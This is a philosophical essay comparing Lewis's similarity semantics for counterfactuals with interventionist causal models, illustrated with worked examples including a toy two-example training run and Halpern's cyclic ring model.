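# Do causal models of training add anything to Lewis's analysis of counterfactuals?

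## Two accounts of what would have happened, and a small training run to test them on

A counterfactual is a claim of the form "if A had been the case, C would have been the case". Philosophers call A the antecedent and C the consequent. For example, a cook might say that a steak would have come off the grill rare if the flame had been low. Or suppose a language model gives confident and wrong advice about drug doses, and an engineer says it would not do so if the team had kept a certain batch of forum posts out of the training data. In fact the flame was high and the posts went in, so nobody can observe the low flame or the filtered training run. The cook and the engineer may still both be right, and a theory of counterfactuals has to explain what would make them right.

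The two main accounts of counterfactuals are the similarity analysis and the interventionist account. The philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed the similarity analysis in parallel around 1970. On this analysis, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the worlds most similar to ours among those where its antecedent holds. The interventionist account came out of statistics, econometrics and computer science, and its present form is largely due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward. On this account, one writes down a model of what causes what, changes one part of it, leaves the rest alone and recomputes. It is still disputed whether this improves on Lewis's analysis or only restates it in equations.

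### Lewis's truth condition

A possible world is a complete way things might have gone. Lewis thought that such worlds exist as concretely as our own, but most philosophers who use his analysis do not assume this. According to *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (Lewis 1979), "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true if some accessible world where A and C both hold is more similar overall to our world than any world where A holds and C does not. The word "accessible" allows us to ignore worlds too remote to matter. If A holds in no accessible world, the counterfactual is vacuously true.

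In some worlds where the flame is low, the steak comes off rare and nearly everything else is the same as in our world. In others, the steak is well done anyway, because the cook forgot it for an hour or because heat works differently there. These worlds differ from ours more than a low flame requires, so the cook's claim is true.

Lewis's wording is more roundabout than "C holds in the closest world where A holds", which is close to what Stalnaker proposed in *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968). Stalnaker used a selection function, which takes an antecedent and a world and returns a single world. The conditional is true if its consequent holds in the selected world. The antecedent must hold there too. If the antecedent already holds in the starting world, the function must return that world, since nothing resembles a world more than the world itself. The selections must also fit a single consistent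 ordering of worlds. For an impossible antecedent, the function returns an "absurd world" in which everything is true.

Lewis, in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, objected that there may be no single closest world. Bizet was French and Verdi Italian. Suppose they had been compatriots. A world where both are French and a world where both are Italian may be equally close to ours. In that case, Lewis's analysis makes it true that they would have been both French or both Italian, but makes neither "they would have been French" nor "they would have been Italian" true. Stalnaker's function must still select one world, which commits his account to conditional excluded middle, the principle that for any A and C, either "if A, C" or "if A, not C" is true. The principle looks too strong in the Bizet case, but it has defenders. Mandelkern (2018), in *Talking About Worlds*, argues that it looks much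 better when we consider how probable people take conditionals to be, instead of which ones they would assert.

Lewis also worried that there may be no closest worlds. Suppose he had been over seven feet tall. A world where he is half an inch over seven feet is closer to the actual one than a world where he is an inch over, a world where he is a quarter of an inch over is closer still, and so on without end. If a counterfactual only had to hold in all the closest worlds, any consequent would come out true here, because there are no closest worlds. The comparative wording avoids this because it requires only that some world with A and C is closer than every world with A and without C. When the variables take finitely many values, the problem does not arise, and it is safe to use the shorter formula that C holds in all the most similar worlds where A holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's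 *Counterfactuals* (2019) uses this formula for ease of exposition. The only formal difference it leaves between Lewis's theory and Stalnaker's is that Stalnaker allows at most one closest world.

### Why the past stays put

None of this settles what counts as similar. Lewis thought this vagueness was a virtue, because counterfactuals are vague too. We could say that if Caesar had been in command in Korea, he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults. Either answer is right in some conversation, though not both in the same one. But ordinary usage fairly consistently treats the future as depending on the present, while it treats the past as staying what it was.

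In Lewis's example, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But one could also argue that Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack, who is generous by nature, would help. The second argument is an example of backtracking, which is reasoning from a supposed change in an effect to a change in its earlier causes. Lewis allows that a listener may go along with it for a while, and he notes that English speakers mark it with the phrase "would have to have been". Without further prompting, people soon return to the usual reading, on which the quarrel still took place and Jim somehow overcame his pride. Lewis calls this the standard resolution of vagueness.

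Lewis considered writing the fixed past into the definition. We would take a world exactly like ours until shortly before the time of the antecedent, change as little as possible to make the antecedent true, let events unfold under the actual laws, and see what happens. The short run-up avoids absurd jumps, since a match that lay a foot from the box has to travel to it before anyone can strike it. Lewis granted that this method, which resembles the interventionist account, works for a wide range of cases. He still rejected it as a general analysis because it gives no guidance on "if kangaroos had no tails", which concerns no particular time, and because it rules out time travel by stipulation.

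So Lewis tried to derive the fixed past from similarity. Suppose the laws of nature are deterministic. Then a world that differs from ours today must either differ from it at every earlier time too, or break our laws somewhere, which Lewis calls a miracle. He counts a world that matches our history perfectly for a long stretch and then has a small miracle as more similar to ours than a world that has no miracle but a different past throughout. The closest world in which Jim asks is therefore one that matches ours until shortly before he asks, when a few extra neurons fire in his head.

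Lewis thought that a small miracle could make a world match our past perfectly, but not our future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains why with an example from Adam Elga. Gretta cracks an egg at eight o'clock, fries it and eats it. A world where she does not crack it, but where everything after eight goes just as it did, would need an egg in the pan, an empty shell in the bin, traces of raw egg on her fingers and a false memory in her head, each produced by its own miracle. One miracle just before eight is enough to stop her cracking the egg while keeping everything earlier the same. On Lewis's account, the past stays fixed because events leave many traces after them and few before them. That is a fact about worlds like ours, and he did not claim that it holds in every possible world.

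### Causal models and interventions

The interventionist account starts instead from a causal model, for which *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (Halpern 2018) gives the standard definition. A causal model has a finite set U of exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and a finite set V of endogenous variables, whose values the model explains. Each variable has a range of possible values. Each endogenous variable X also has an equation, a function F_X that returns the value of X given the values of all the other variables. A context u assigns a value to every exogenous variable. A model is acyclic if its variables can be ordered so that each depends only on earlier ones. In an acyclic model, a context determines the values of all the endogenous variables, which can be found by solving the equations in order.

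An intervention replaces the equation for X with a constant, X = x, and leaves every other equation as it was. Write M for the original model and M_x for the altered one. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, defines the counterfactual in a single line:

Y_x(u) = Y_{M_x}(u)

The left side stands for the value Y would have had in context u if X had been x. The right side is the value of Y found by solving M_x in that context.

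The cook's steak will do as a first calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes a gas grill with three equations:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob, the gas level and the flame run from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). In the actual context, someone has connected the gas, turned the knob to 3, pressed the igniter and put the meat on. The gas level is 3 × 1 = 3, the flame is 3 × 1 = 3, and the meat is well done. To find out what would have happened if the flame had been low, we replace the equation for Flame with Flame = 1. The gas level is still 3, because nothing in its equation has changed. The meat is now 1 × 1 = 1, which is rare, so the cook was right.

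In the calculation, a low flame with a full gas supply doesn't imply that somebody turned the knob down, though we would ordinarily infer that. Removing the flame's equation cuts the flame off from its causes, so the change can affect only what the flame causes. Lewis had to argue from traces and miracles to exclude backtracking, but here the definition of an intervention excludes it. What removing the equation represents in the world is a separate question. Woodward takes an intervention to be a causal process of its own, independent of the other variables in the model, like the coin toss that decides who gets the drug in a clinical trial. But according to the encyclopedia entry, it could equally well be one of Lewis's small miracles. The two accounts are close enough here that it may be unclear what they disagree about.

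The two accounts differ in what a person has to supply to get an answer. Lewis's requires a judgement of overall similarity between worlds, while the interventionist's requires a set of equations, and its answer depends on those equations being right. Halpern illustrates this with a forest fire (FF), a bolt of lightning (L) and a match dropped by an arsonist (MD), where each variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If either the lightning or the match is enough to start the fire, the equation is FF = max(L, MD). If the wood is so wet that the fire needs both, it is FF = min(L, MD). Suppose both happened and the forest burned. Under the max equation, it would still have burned without the lightning, but under the min equation it would not, although the observed facts are the same.

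### Predicting a change and looking back on one

The grill example gave the whole context. Usually part of the context is unknown, and then two questions that sound alike can have different answers. Pearl phrases them as "What if I make it happen?" and "What if I had acted differently?" The first is about an intervention, and answering it means predicting what tends to follow when one makes a certain change. The second is a counterfactual about what would have followed in an observed case, given everything known about how that case actually turned out.

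Pearl answers the backward-looking question in three steps. The first, abduction, uses the evidence about what happened to update the probabilities of the possible contexts. The second, action, replaces the equation for the antecedent variable with the supposed value. The third, prediction, solves the altered model using the updated probabilities.

Some invented numbers for the forest show how much the abduction step can matter. Suppose lightning and arson each happen on one day in ten, independently, and either is enough to cause a fire. A ranger wants to know how often the forest would burn if she could stop all lightning. Setting L to 0 leaves only the fires caused by arson, so the answer is 10 per cent of days. Now suppose a fire has burned, nobody knows what started it, and she asks whether the forest would have burned without lightning. Fires happen on 19 per cent of days (1 − 0.9 ×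 0.9) and arson on 10 per cent, so the probability of arson given the fire is 0.10/0.19, or about 53 per cent. With L set to 0, the forest burns exactly when there was arson, so the probability that it would still have burned is also about 53 per cent. The two calculations use the same model and the same intervention, and differ only in that the second first updates the probability of arson given the fire.

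Experiments can often settle the predictive question but not the other one. Pearl's example is the share of patients who recovered under a treatment and would not have recovered without it. No trial measures this directly, since no one can both treat and not treat the same patient. If half of each group in a trial recovers, the drug may do nothing, or it may cure half of the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. *What is a counterfactual*, an introductory post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates a similar difficulty with a game that uses dice. To say how a round would have gone after a different move, one must know whether the player would have had "the same" die roll or a fresh one.

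### One weight and two examples

A training run small enough to do by hand will let the two accounts be compared on equal terms. The system has a single weight w, which is the number that training adjusts. It starts at 0. Training shows it two examples in turn, each with a label y that serves as a target, and after each example the weight moves halfway towards the label:

w ← w + 0.5(y − w)

This is gradient descent on squared error with a step size of 0.5. Before training begins, a data filter S sets both labels to 1 if S = 1 and to 0 if S = 0. In the actual run, S = 1. The trained system shows behaviour B if its final weight is greater than a threshold θ.

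Written as a causal model, the run has one exogenous variable U, for whatever led the engineers to choose the filter setting, and these equations:

- S = U
- y1 = S
- y2 = S
- w1 = 0.5 × y1
- w2 = w1 + 0.5(y2 − w1)
- B = 1 if w2 > θ, and otherwise B = 0

A causal model of training is a model of this kind whose variables are the choices made in training, the weights at each step and the behaviour of the finished system. A realistic one would also have variables for the reward, the order of the data and the random seed (the number from which a program generates its "random" choices), and it would have many more weights. In the context U = 1, the first update raises the weight from 0 to 0.5 and the second raises it to 0.75. Interventions on the labels give the other rows.

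| Supposition | y1 | y2 | Weight after first example | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the actual run) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Only y1 set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only y2 set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Both set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second label counts twice as much as the first, because the second update halves the value left by the first. Substituting one equation into the other gives w2 = 0.25 × y1 + 0.5 × y2. With a threshold of 0.4, the system would still have shown the behaviour if the first label had been 0, but not if the second had been.

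Suppose y1 had been 0. If we backtrack to its cause, we conclude that the filter must have been at 0, so y2 and the final weight would also have been 0. Intervening on y1 instead leaves the filter and y2 unchanged and gives a final weight of 0.5. Lewis's standard resolution also gives 0.5. In the most similar world, the filter runs as it did, a small miracle flips one stored bit before training reads y1, and everything after that follows the actual laws. The two accounts agree on every row of the table, so this version of the example cannot decide between them. Testing them requires a harder version, for instance one whose supposition does not say which label changes.

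A training run is an unusual test case for this debate because its mechanism is known at the level of weights and labels. An engineer wrote the update rule and a computer carried it out. In medicine or economics, the equations are guesses that researchers test against data, so two people who disagree about a counterfactual may simply disagree about the mechanism. With a training run, they can disagree only about what the counterfactual means or which variables to use to describe the run. The run can also be repeated, unlike a patient's illness. One can reset the weight to 0, change the first label, train again and get 0.5.

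These advantages have limits. A rerun is a separate event, and it is evidence about the original run only to the extent that it reproduces everything the supposition was meant to leave unchanged, which in practice includes the random seed and the order of the data. Retraining a large model can cost as much as the original training. And someone who knows the rule for every update in a network with billions of weights still can't tell, without running the training, whether the finished system will give bad advice about drug doses.

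There are three main views of how the two accounts are related. The first is that causal models are a special case of Lewis's theory, because Halpern proves that, for acyclic models and a restricted language, a suitable class of possible-world structures yields the same valid formulas. The second, which Pearl prefers, is that mechanisms give better answers than similarity, because the equations determine what changes and what stays the same without first comparing how close worlds are. The third is that causal models depend on counterfactuals for their meaning. On this view, an equation such as y1 = S is shorthand for what the label would have been under each setting of the filter, so it cannot explain why those counterfactuals are true.

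## The view that causal models are a special case of Lewis's theory

Lewis left open what counts as similar, which makes it easy to fit causal models into his analysis. For each supposition, the equations of an acyclic model determine exactly one way things would have gone. Anyone who accepts that answer can call it the most similar world in which the supposition holds. Replacing an equation and solving the rest, as interventionists do, would then be a convenient way of finding Lewis's closest world, not a rival to his theory.

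David Galles and Pearl gave this view its best-known statement in 1998. For acyclic models, they wrote, "the causal model framework does not add any restrictions to counterfactuals" beyond those of Lewis's framework. They argued for this by comparing axioms, which are forms of sentence that hold in every model of a given kind. Let [X = x] Y = y stand for "if X had been x, Y would have been y". In the form in which Halpern restates them, their three main axioms for causal models are:

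- Effectiveness: [X = x] X = x. A variable takes whatever value one sets it to.
- Composition: if [X = x] W = w and [X = x] Y = y, then [X = x, W = w] Y = y. Setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway makes no further difference.
- Reversibility: if [X = x, W = w] Y = y and [X = x, Y = y] W = w, then [X = x] Y = y. If two values would each bring about the other, both are there already.

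In the training run with two examples, setting the first label to 0 leaves the second at 1 and gives a final weight of 0.5. By composition, setting the first label to 0 and the second to 1 also gives 0.5. Reversibility applies less often. Setting the first label to 0 makes the weight after the first example 0, but setting that weight to 0 leaves the label at 1. The label affects the weight but not the reverse, so we can't conclude that the weight was 0 in the original run.

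Galles and Pearl showed that causal models satisfy every axiom in one of Lewis's systems that they considered relevant. Halpern points out that this supports the opposite of their claim, because if causal models obey all of Lewis's axioms and reversibility as well, they add a restriction to his framework. Pearl told Halpern in 2010 that he had meant the words "for recursive models" to limit the possible worlds as well as the equations. But nobody had yet defined a recursive, or acyclic, set of possible worlds.

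Lewis's framework allows reversibility to fail. Halpern's counterexample uses three abstract variables, but we can retell it as a story about a café. The café is closed, and Ann and Ben are both at home. In the closest other world, the café is open and both still stay at home. In the next closest, it is open and both are there. All other worlds are further away. So if the café had been open and Ann had been there, Ben would have been there too, and the same holds with the names swapped. Reversibility then implies that both would have been there if the café had been open, but in the closest world where it is open, both stay at home.

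### From equations to an ordering of worlds, and back

Halpern calls an ordering of worlds recursive if the variables can be listed so that supposing a change to a later variable never alters an earlier one, whatever else one has already supposed. This rules out backtracking. The café ordering is not recursive, because whichever of Ann and Ben is listed first, supposing that the other is at the café changes where the first one is.

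Halpern then proves that every acyclic causal model has a matching recursive ordering. A world here is any assignment of values to the variables, whether or not it satisfies the equations. The actual world is the solution of the equations in the actual context. Halpern stipulates that the closest world where X = x is the solution of the altered model M_x in the same context, and leaves much of the rest of the ordering open.

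In the training run, the filter setting, the two labels and the behaviour each have two possible values, as does the weight after the first example (0 or 0.5). The final weight has four, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 128 worlds in the actual context. Most of them violate the arithmetic of the training run, for instance because both labels are 1 and the final weight is 0. The closest world in which the first label is 0 is the one that the intervention gives, with the filter still at 1.

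What makes this world closest is less obvious. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Galles and Pearl measured the distance between two worlds by the number of local interventions needed to turn one into the other. By that measure two worlds tie, because a single intervention on either the first label or the filter makes the first label 0. The intervention on the filter also changes the second label.

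A different rule breaks the tie and works for any acyclic model. We compare two worlds at the first variable, in causal order, whose equation holds in one world but not the other, and the world where it holds is closer. The world that results from an intervention can break only the equations of the variables named in the supposition. Any other world where the supposition holds must first differ from that world at a variable the supposition doesn't name, and there it breaks an equation that the intervention left intact. So the world that results from the intervention is always the closest one where the supposition holds. The rule also resembles Lewis's preference for a world that matches ours for as long as possible and has its miracle late.

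Halpern's second construction goes from a recursive ordering back to equations. It takes the variables in order and sets the first to a constant, its actual value. Each later variable's equation lists, for every combination of values the earlier variables could have, the value that the variable has in the closest world with that combination. For example, whatever the first label is, the second label is 0 in the closest world where the filter is 0, and 1 in the closest world where the filter is 1, so its equation is again y2 = S.

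The same sentences are therefore valid in acyclic causal models and in recursive orderings, so the 1998 claim is true given Pearl's later explanation. The result covers only suppositions that give one or more variables definite values. It does not cover nested counterfactuals or suppositions containing "or", although Lewis's analysis handles both.

### A ring that no ordering can reproduce

Some models with feedback also give definite answers. Pearl's usual requirement is only that the equations have exactly one solution in every context and after every intervention. Galles and Pearl's argument, if it worked, should cover all such models, but Halpern found one that it does not cover. It has three variables, each either 0 or 1:

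- X1 is 1 if X3 is 1 and X2 is 0, and otherwise 0
- X2 is 1 if X1 is 1 and X3 is 0, and otherwise 0
- X3 is 1 if X2 is 1 and X1 is 0, and otherwise 0

Each variable switches on the next one in the ring and blocks the one before it. Without any intervention, the only solution is that all three are 0. If we set X1 to 1, X3 is 0, because X3 can be 1 only when X1 is 0. X2 is then 1, because X1 is 1 and X3 is 0. Setting X2 or X3 to 1 works the same way.

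| Supposition | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X2 set to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X3 set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose some ordering of worlds gave these answers, and write 110 for the world where X1 and X2 are 1 and X3 is 0. The closest world where X1 is 1 is 110. X2 is also 1 in 110, but the closest world where X2 is 1 is 011, so 011 must be closer to the actual world than 110. X3 is 1 in 011, but the closest world where X3 is 1 is 101, so 101 must be closer than 011. Since 101 is closer than 011 and 011 is closer than 110, 101 must be closer than 110. But X1 is 1 in 101, and the closest world where X1 is 1 is 110, so 110 must also be closer than 101, which is a contradiction. Weighing the respects of similarity differently doesn't help, because the argument doesn't depend on how they are weighed.

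In his proof, Halpern considers the closest world in which at least one of the three variables is 1. This supposition contains "or", and he traces the gap in the 1998 argument to suppositions of this kind. Galles and Pearl had dismissed one of Lewis's axioms as irrelevant because it has "or" in the antecedent, which their language does not allow. But a derivation can begin and end with sentences of their language and still need such an axiom in the middle.

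The ring also shows that reversibility rules out little. The thesis *Causal modeling reversibility and logics of counterfactuals* describes it as a principle of irreversibility, under which two events cannot counterfactually depend on each other. Yet Pearl's logic permits rings of three or more events. It is hard to see why a theory of causation should forbid a ring of two events but allow a ring of three.

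*Filtering semantics for counterfactuals* (Santorio 2014) contains an everyday counterpart of the ring. Billy is pursuing Andy, Charlie is pursuing Billy, and Andy is pursuing Charlie. All three were invited to a party that is going on now. Each would go if the person they like were there without the person who is pursuing them, and each knows what the others have decided. Nobody went. If Andy were at the party, Billy would be there, but Charlie would stay away because of Andy. The same reasoning applies to the other two, and the three conditions for going are exactly Halpern's three equations.

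Santorio concludes that Lewis's semantics gets these English sentences wrong, and that merging it with causal models produces a new semantics. In his version, the background to a counterfactual is a set of premises, each paired with the question it answers. One premise gives the conditions under which Andy goes, and is paired with the question of whether he goes. The supposition that Andy is there settles that question, so we remove the premise and keep the other two. Together with the supposition, they imply that Billy goes and Charlie stays away. A supposition about Billy removes a different premise. In terms of worlds, the ordering changes with the antecedent, whereas Lewis holds it fixed when comparing antecedents. *Interventions in Premise Semantics* (Santorio 2019) defends the same conclusion at greater length.

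### Which models with feedback Lewis's logic can handle

Halpern suspects that the cyclic models people need in practice will mostly fit Lewis's framework. The philosopher Jiji Zhang later made progress on identifying which ones do, proposing two conditions in 2013. A model is solution-ful if its equations have at least one solution in every context. It is solution-conservative if, whenever some solution under the supposition X = x has Y = y, every solution under X = x and Y = y together is also a solution under X = x.

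Zhang showed that a model meets both conditions exactly when it satisfies the causal counterparts of all the axioms in one of Lewis's systems. But the ring meets both conditions, as does every model that always has a single solution. So a model can satisfy all of Lewis's axioms that its language can express without corresponding to any ordering of worlds.

Fang and Zhang (2023), in *A Characterization of Lewisian Causal Models*, close the gap. They require the unaltered equations to have exactly one solution in each context, and the two conditions of 2013 to hold after every intervention. They also require that if each intervention in a series has a solution compatible with the next, and the last has a solution compatible with the first, then the first also has a solution compatible with the last. Halpern's ring fails this condition. Setting X1 gives X2, setting X2 gives X3, and setting X3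 gives X1, so setting X1 would have to allow a solution in which X3 is 1, and it doesn't.

The result is simpler for models that always have a single solution. These models fit Stalnaker's version of the theory, which has one closest world per antecedent, exactly when they contain no cycle of counterfactual dependence. Their equations can therefore refer to one another in a loop without conflicting with Lewis's theory, as long as the loop never produces a cycle of counterfactuals like the one in the party example.

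### Building the equations into the worlds

In his impossibility proof, Halpern translates "setting X1 to 1" as the supposition that X1 is 1. Lorini (2023), in *A Rule-Based Modal View of Causal Reasoning*, offers another translation for models whose variables have two values. Each of his worlds consists of a list of facts and a "causal base" of formulas that the facts must satisfy. One world is at least as close to the actual one as another if it keeps every formula in the actual causal base that the other keeps. Lorini proves that, as long as the equations still have a solution after the intervention, an interventionist counterfactual is equivalent to a Lewisian one with the antecedent "if the equation for X had been X = x".

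This theorem doesn't require an acyclic model, but it is consistent with Halpern's because the worlds are different. In the closest world where the equation for X1 is X1 = 1, X2 is also 1, but only because of its old equation. That world is therefore not a candidate for the closest world where the equation for X2 is X2 = 1, so the circle doesn't arise. However, the antecedent now describes a replaced equation, which is an intervention. A follower of Lewis may be happy to call the replacement a change of law, but an interventionist could fairly reply that the intervention has moved from the semantics into the sentence.

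Aguilera-Ventura, Lorini and colleagues try to do without interventions altogether. They compare worlds by both their facts and their causal bases, and they define a small miracle as a minimal change to the causal base that makes the antecedent possible. From this they recover Halpern's account of when one event actually caused another, provided the causal graph is acyclic.

The theory gives weaker answers than one would like to simple questions. In the paper's example, a video game has three keys, and pressing the third makes a character jump, but nobody is pressing any of them. In one world where the third key is pressed, the rule holds and the character jumps. In another, the rule fails and the character stands still, as it actually does. The first world keeps more of the laws and the second keeps more of the facts, so neither is closer. The theory therefore implies only that the character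 might jump if the player pressed the key. To conclude that it would jump, one has to add to the antecedent that the rule stays in force. The trained system has the same problem. If the label had been different, the weight might have followed the update rule, or the rule might have failed and left the weight unchanged. Lewis himself would not have called this a tie, because he gave approximate agreement in particular facts little or no importance.

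Their similarity relation is also formally looser than Lewis's. It leaves many pairs of worlds incomparable, and it allows a world with the same facts and an extra law to be as close to the actual world as the actual world is to itself. So the theory differs somewhat from Lewis's, even though it has no interventions.

### Feedback between a model and its data

An ordinary training run is acyclic when written out step by step. The weights after step 500 depend on the weights after step 499 and a batch of data, never on later weights. This is true even if the system generates its own training examples, because the version at step 499 produces the examples for step 500. Each weight stored in a computer can take only finitely many values, so Halpern's equivalence holds for the run however large the network is.

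Feedback appears in a causal model when we describe a long process with too few variables. Suppose people paste a language model's answers into forums, and developers collect forum posts to train the next version. Let H be 1 if people post bad advice about drug doses of their own accord, D be 1 if the training data contains such advice, and M be 1 if the model gives it. If we treat the whole process as a single step, the equations are D = max(H, M) and M = D. When H is 1, all three variables are 1. When we set H to 0, the equations become D = M and M = D, which have two solutions. In one, the advice never appears, and in the other, each version of the model learns it from the previous version's output.

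A counterfactual in a causal model is true only if its consequent holds in every solution, so neither "the model would have been fine" nor "the model would have given bad advice" is true. Lewis can accept this, since he already allows a tie between worlds where Bizet and Verdi are both French and worlds where both are Italian. The case is harder for him if H was actually 0 and the model is fine. Then "if nobody had posted bad advice, the model would have been fine" has a true antecedent and a true consequent. On Lewis's theory that is enough to make it true, because no other world is as close to ours as our own. But the causal model still has a second solution, in which the model gives bad advice, so the sentence is false there. Fang and Zhang find that in the more natural class of causal models, the actual world is always among the closest worlds but not always the only closest one.

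Writing out the steps removes the problem. Let each round's data depend on what people post in that round and on the previous round's model, and let the initial model give no bad advice. The model stays fine if people never post bad advice, but if they post some in the first round and then stop, every later version gives bad advice. The one-step equations did not distinguish between supposing that people never posted bad advice and supposing that they stopped. An engineer who asks about the effect of the forum posts needs to decide which she means.

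With some kinds of feedback, the one-step equations have no solution. In Lorini's example about nuclear energy, Cath is in favour if and only if Ann and Bob both are, Mary is in favour unless Cath is in favour and Ted is against, and Bob agrees with Mary. If Ann is in favour and Ted is against, then Cath agrees with Bob, Mary disagrees with Cath, and Bob agrees with Mary, so Bob would have to be in favour if and only if he was against. Real people in this position would keep changing their minds, which the equations can express only if they include time.

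Halpern doubts that models like the ring describe anything real. He knows of no interesting situation that calls for a cyclic model whose equations always have exactly one solution, and he takes this as a sign that such models represent causation poorly. Some equations in physics, such as those linking pressure and volume, are circular, but he suggests that an acyclic model that includes time might capture any particular case.

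Santorio's party may be a real case, and we can test Halpern's suggestion on it. Suppose nobody is there at the start, and each person decides each hour whether to be there based on who was there the hour before. If something keeps Andy at the party from eight o'clock on, Billy arrives at nine and stays, and Charlie never comes, which are the right answers. But Billy was not there at eight, so this is not a world where Billy is at the party from eight on. It therefore can't be the closest such world, and the circle is broken. If instead Andy only turns up at eight and is then free to leave, he has gone by nine, when Billy arrives. Billy has gone by ten, when Charlie arrives, and they continue in turn all night.

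So Halpern seems to be right about the process, which has an acyclic description that Lewis's framework can match. Santorio still has a point about language, because people who say "if Andy was at the party, Billy would be there" do not mention hours, and a theory of what the sentence means should give the right answer without first rewriting it. For training, the process matters more than the wording, because logs record which data went into which version. The ring is a reason to use enough variables, but it is only weak evidence that training counterfactuals lie outside Lewis's framework.

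### What "special case" concedes

Given the equivalence, every inference that holds for closest worlds in general also holds in acyclic causal models. Interventionists therefore cannot use an example built from such a model to show that the form of Lewis's analysis is wrong. The example can show at most that someone has chosen the wrong ordering of worlds.

Causal models can be a special case of Lewis's theory and still add information to it. The orbits of the planets are a special case of curves, but geometry doesn't make Newton's law of gravitation redundant. In the training run there are 127 worlds besides the actual one, and Lewis's framework allows them to be in any order, which makes about 3 × 10^213 strict orderings. In some of these, the filter was off in the closest world where the first label is 0. The equations rule those orderings out and leave only ones in which the final weight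 in that closest world is 0.5. We need this information to know how the system would have turned out, and Lewis's framework doesn't supply it. Reversibility is also a substantive restriction. The thesis on reversibility adds it to Stalnaker's logic as a further principle and has to modify his semantics to match.

Besides his framework, Lewis had views about which similarities matter most. Halpern's theorem guarantees that some ordering agrees with the equations, but it need not be the one Lewis would choose. Suppose the filter was at 1 and set a million labels to 1, and ask what would have happened if all of them had been 0. The interventionist account changes each label separately and leaves the filter at 1. Lewis thought it most important to avoid large and widespread miracles, and changing a million labels separately seems to be such a miracle. A single small miracle at the filter would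 also make all the labels 0, so his closest world is probably one where the filter was at 0. If the engineers had used the same filter on a second dataset, the two accounts would disagree about whether that dataset would have been different.

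## The view that mechanisms give better answers than similarity

To evaluate a counterfactual in Lewis's framework, someone must first specify which similarities between worlds count. Pearl thinks similarity is the wrong place to start. In his view, counterfactuals rest on the mechanisms that govern the world, and an intervention is the smallest change to a model of those mechanisms that makes the antecedent true. One can then derive an ordering of worlds from the model.

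Pearl supports this view by pointing to how easily people agree about counterfactuals. Most people reject "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", although they know little about Oswald or about Texas in the 1960s. Pearl infers that if they share a measure of similarity, it must be highly structured and compactly stored. A small set of equations would fit this description. To test the claim about Oswald, we set the variable for his shot to 0 and see whether Kennedy is still killed in the model. Pearl admits that the psychological evidence on whether people reason this way is mixed.

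Woodward's case is more practical. He holds that C causes E if some intervention on C would change E, which is why causes are useful to anyone who wants to control something. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation and Manipulability*, suggests that Lewis's "somewhat ad hoc looking" similarity ordering works as well as it does because it roughly picks out the relationships that stay stable under interventions.

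Equations give the right answers only if they have the causes on the correct side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* credits Christopher Hitchcock with pointing out that arithmetic alone does not ensure this. A physicist could rewrite the equation for the tides so that the moon's pull depends on the tides, then set the tides to a new value and calculate a different pull. Woodward replies that some possible intervention on the moon's pull would change the tides, but no possible intervention on the tides would change the moon's pull.

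### Nixon's button

The best-known objection to analysing counterfactuals by similarity comes from Kit Fine's 1975 review of Lewis's book *Counterfactuals*. Suppose President Nixon had a button that launched nuclear missiles. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war" seems true. But a world where he presses it and a wire fails, so that no missiles launch, is much more like ours than a world where most people die. If similarity means what it ordinarily means, the sentence is false on Lewis's analysis.

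Lewis replied in 1979 that the standard resolution of vagueness uses a special kind of similarity, with four priorities in this order:

1. Avoid big, widespread and diverse violations of law.
2. Maximise the region of space and time in which particular facts match ours perfectly.
3. Avoid even small, local and simple violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate match in particular facts, even in matters that concern us greatly.

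Lewis applied these criteria to several worlds where Nixon presses the button. If the laws are deterministic, a world with no miracle has a different past all the way back, so it does badly on perfect match. A world with one small miracle in Nixon's brain matches ours until just before he presses the button, and then war follows. A second small miracle, in the wire, prevents the war, but Nixon still remembers pressing the button and his fingerprint is still on it. The later history therefore matches ours only approximately, which counts for little or nothing and doesn't justify the extra miracle. Removing every trace would restore a perfect match but require a big, diverse miracle. So the closest world is the one with a single small miracle, where war follows.

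Jonathan Bennett's *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* notes that banning miracles from the closest worlds would also solve the problem. But under deterministic laws, this would leave only worlds whose past differs from the actual past.

A causal model can represent the case as War = Button × Wire, where Button is actually 0 and Wire is 1 because the wire works. Setting Button to 1 leaves Wire at 1, so there is a war. Pearl argues that Fine's world changes more than is needed to make "Nixon pressed the button" true.

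This is simpler than Lewis's reply, and Lewis did work backwards from the counterfactuals people already accept to a ranking that would fit them. But anyone who writes War = Button × Wire has also already decided that pressing the button leads to war. The more important difference is that Lewis hoped to derive the direction of dependence from laws and particular facts alone, whereas the modeller writes it into the equations, which has led to a charge of circularity.

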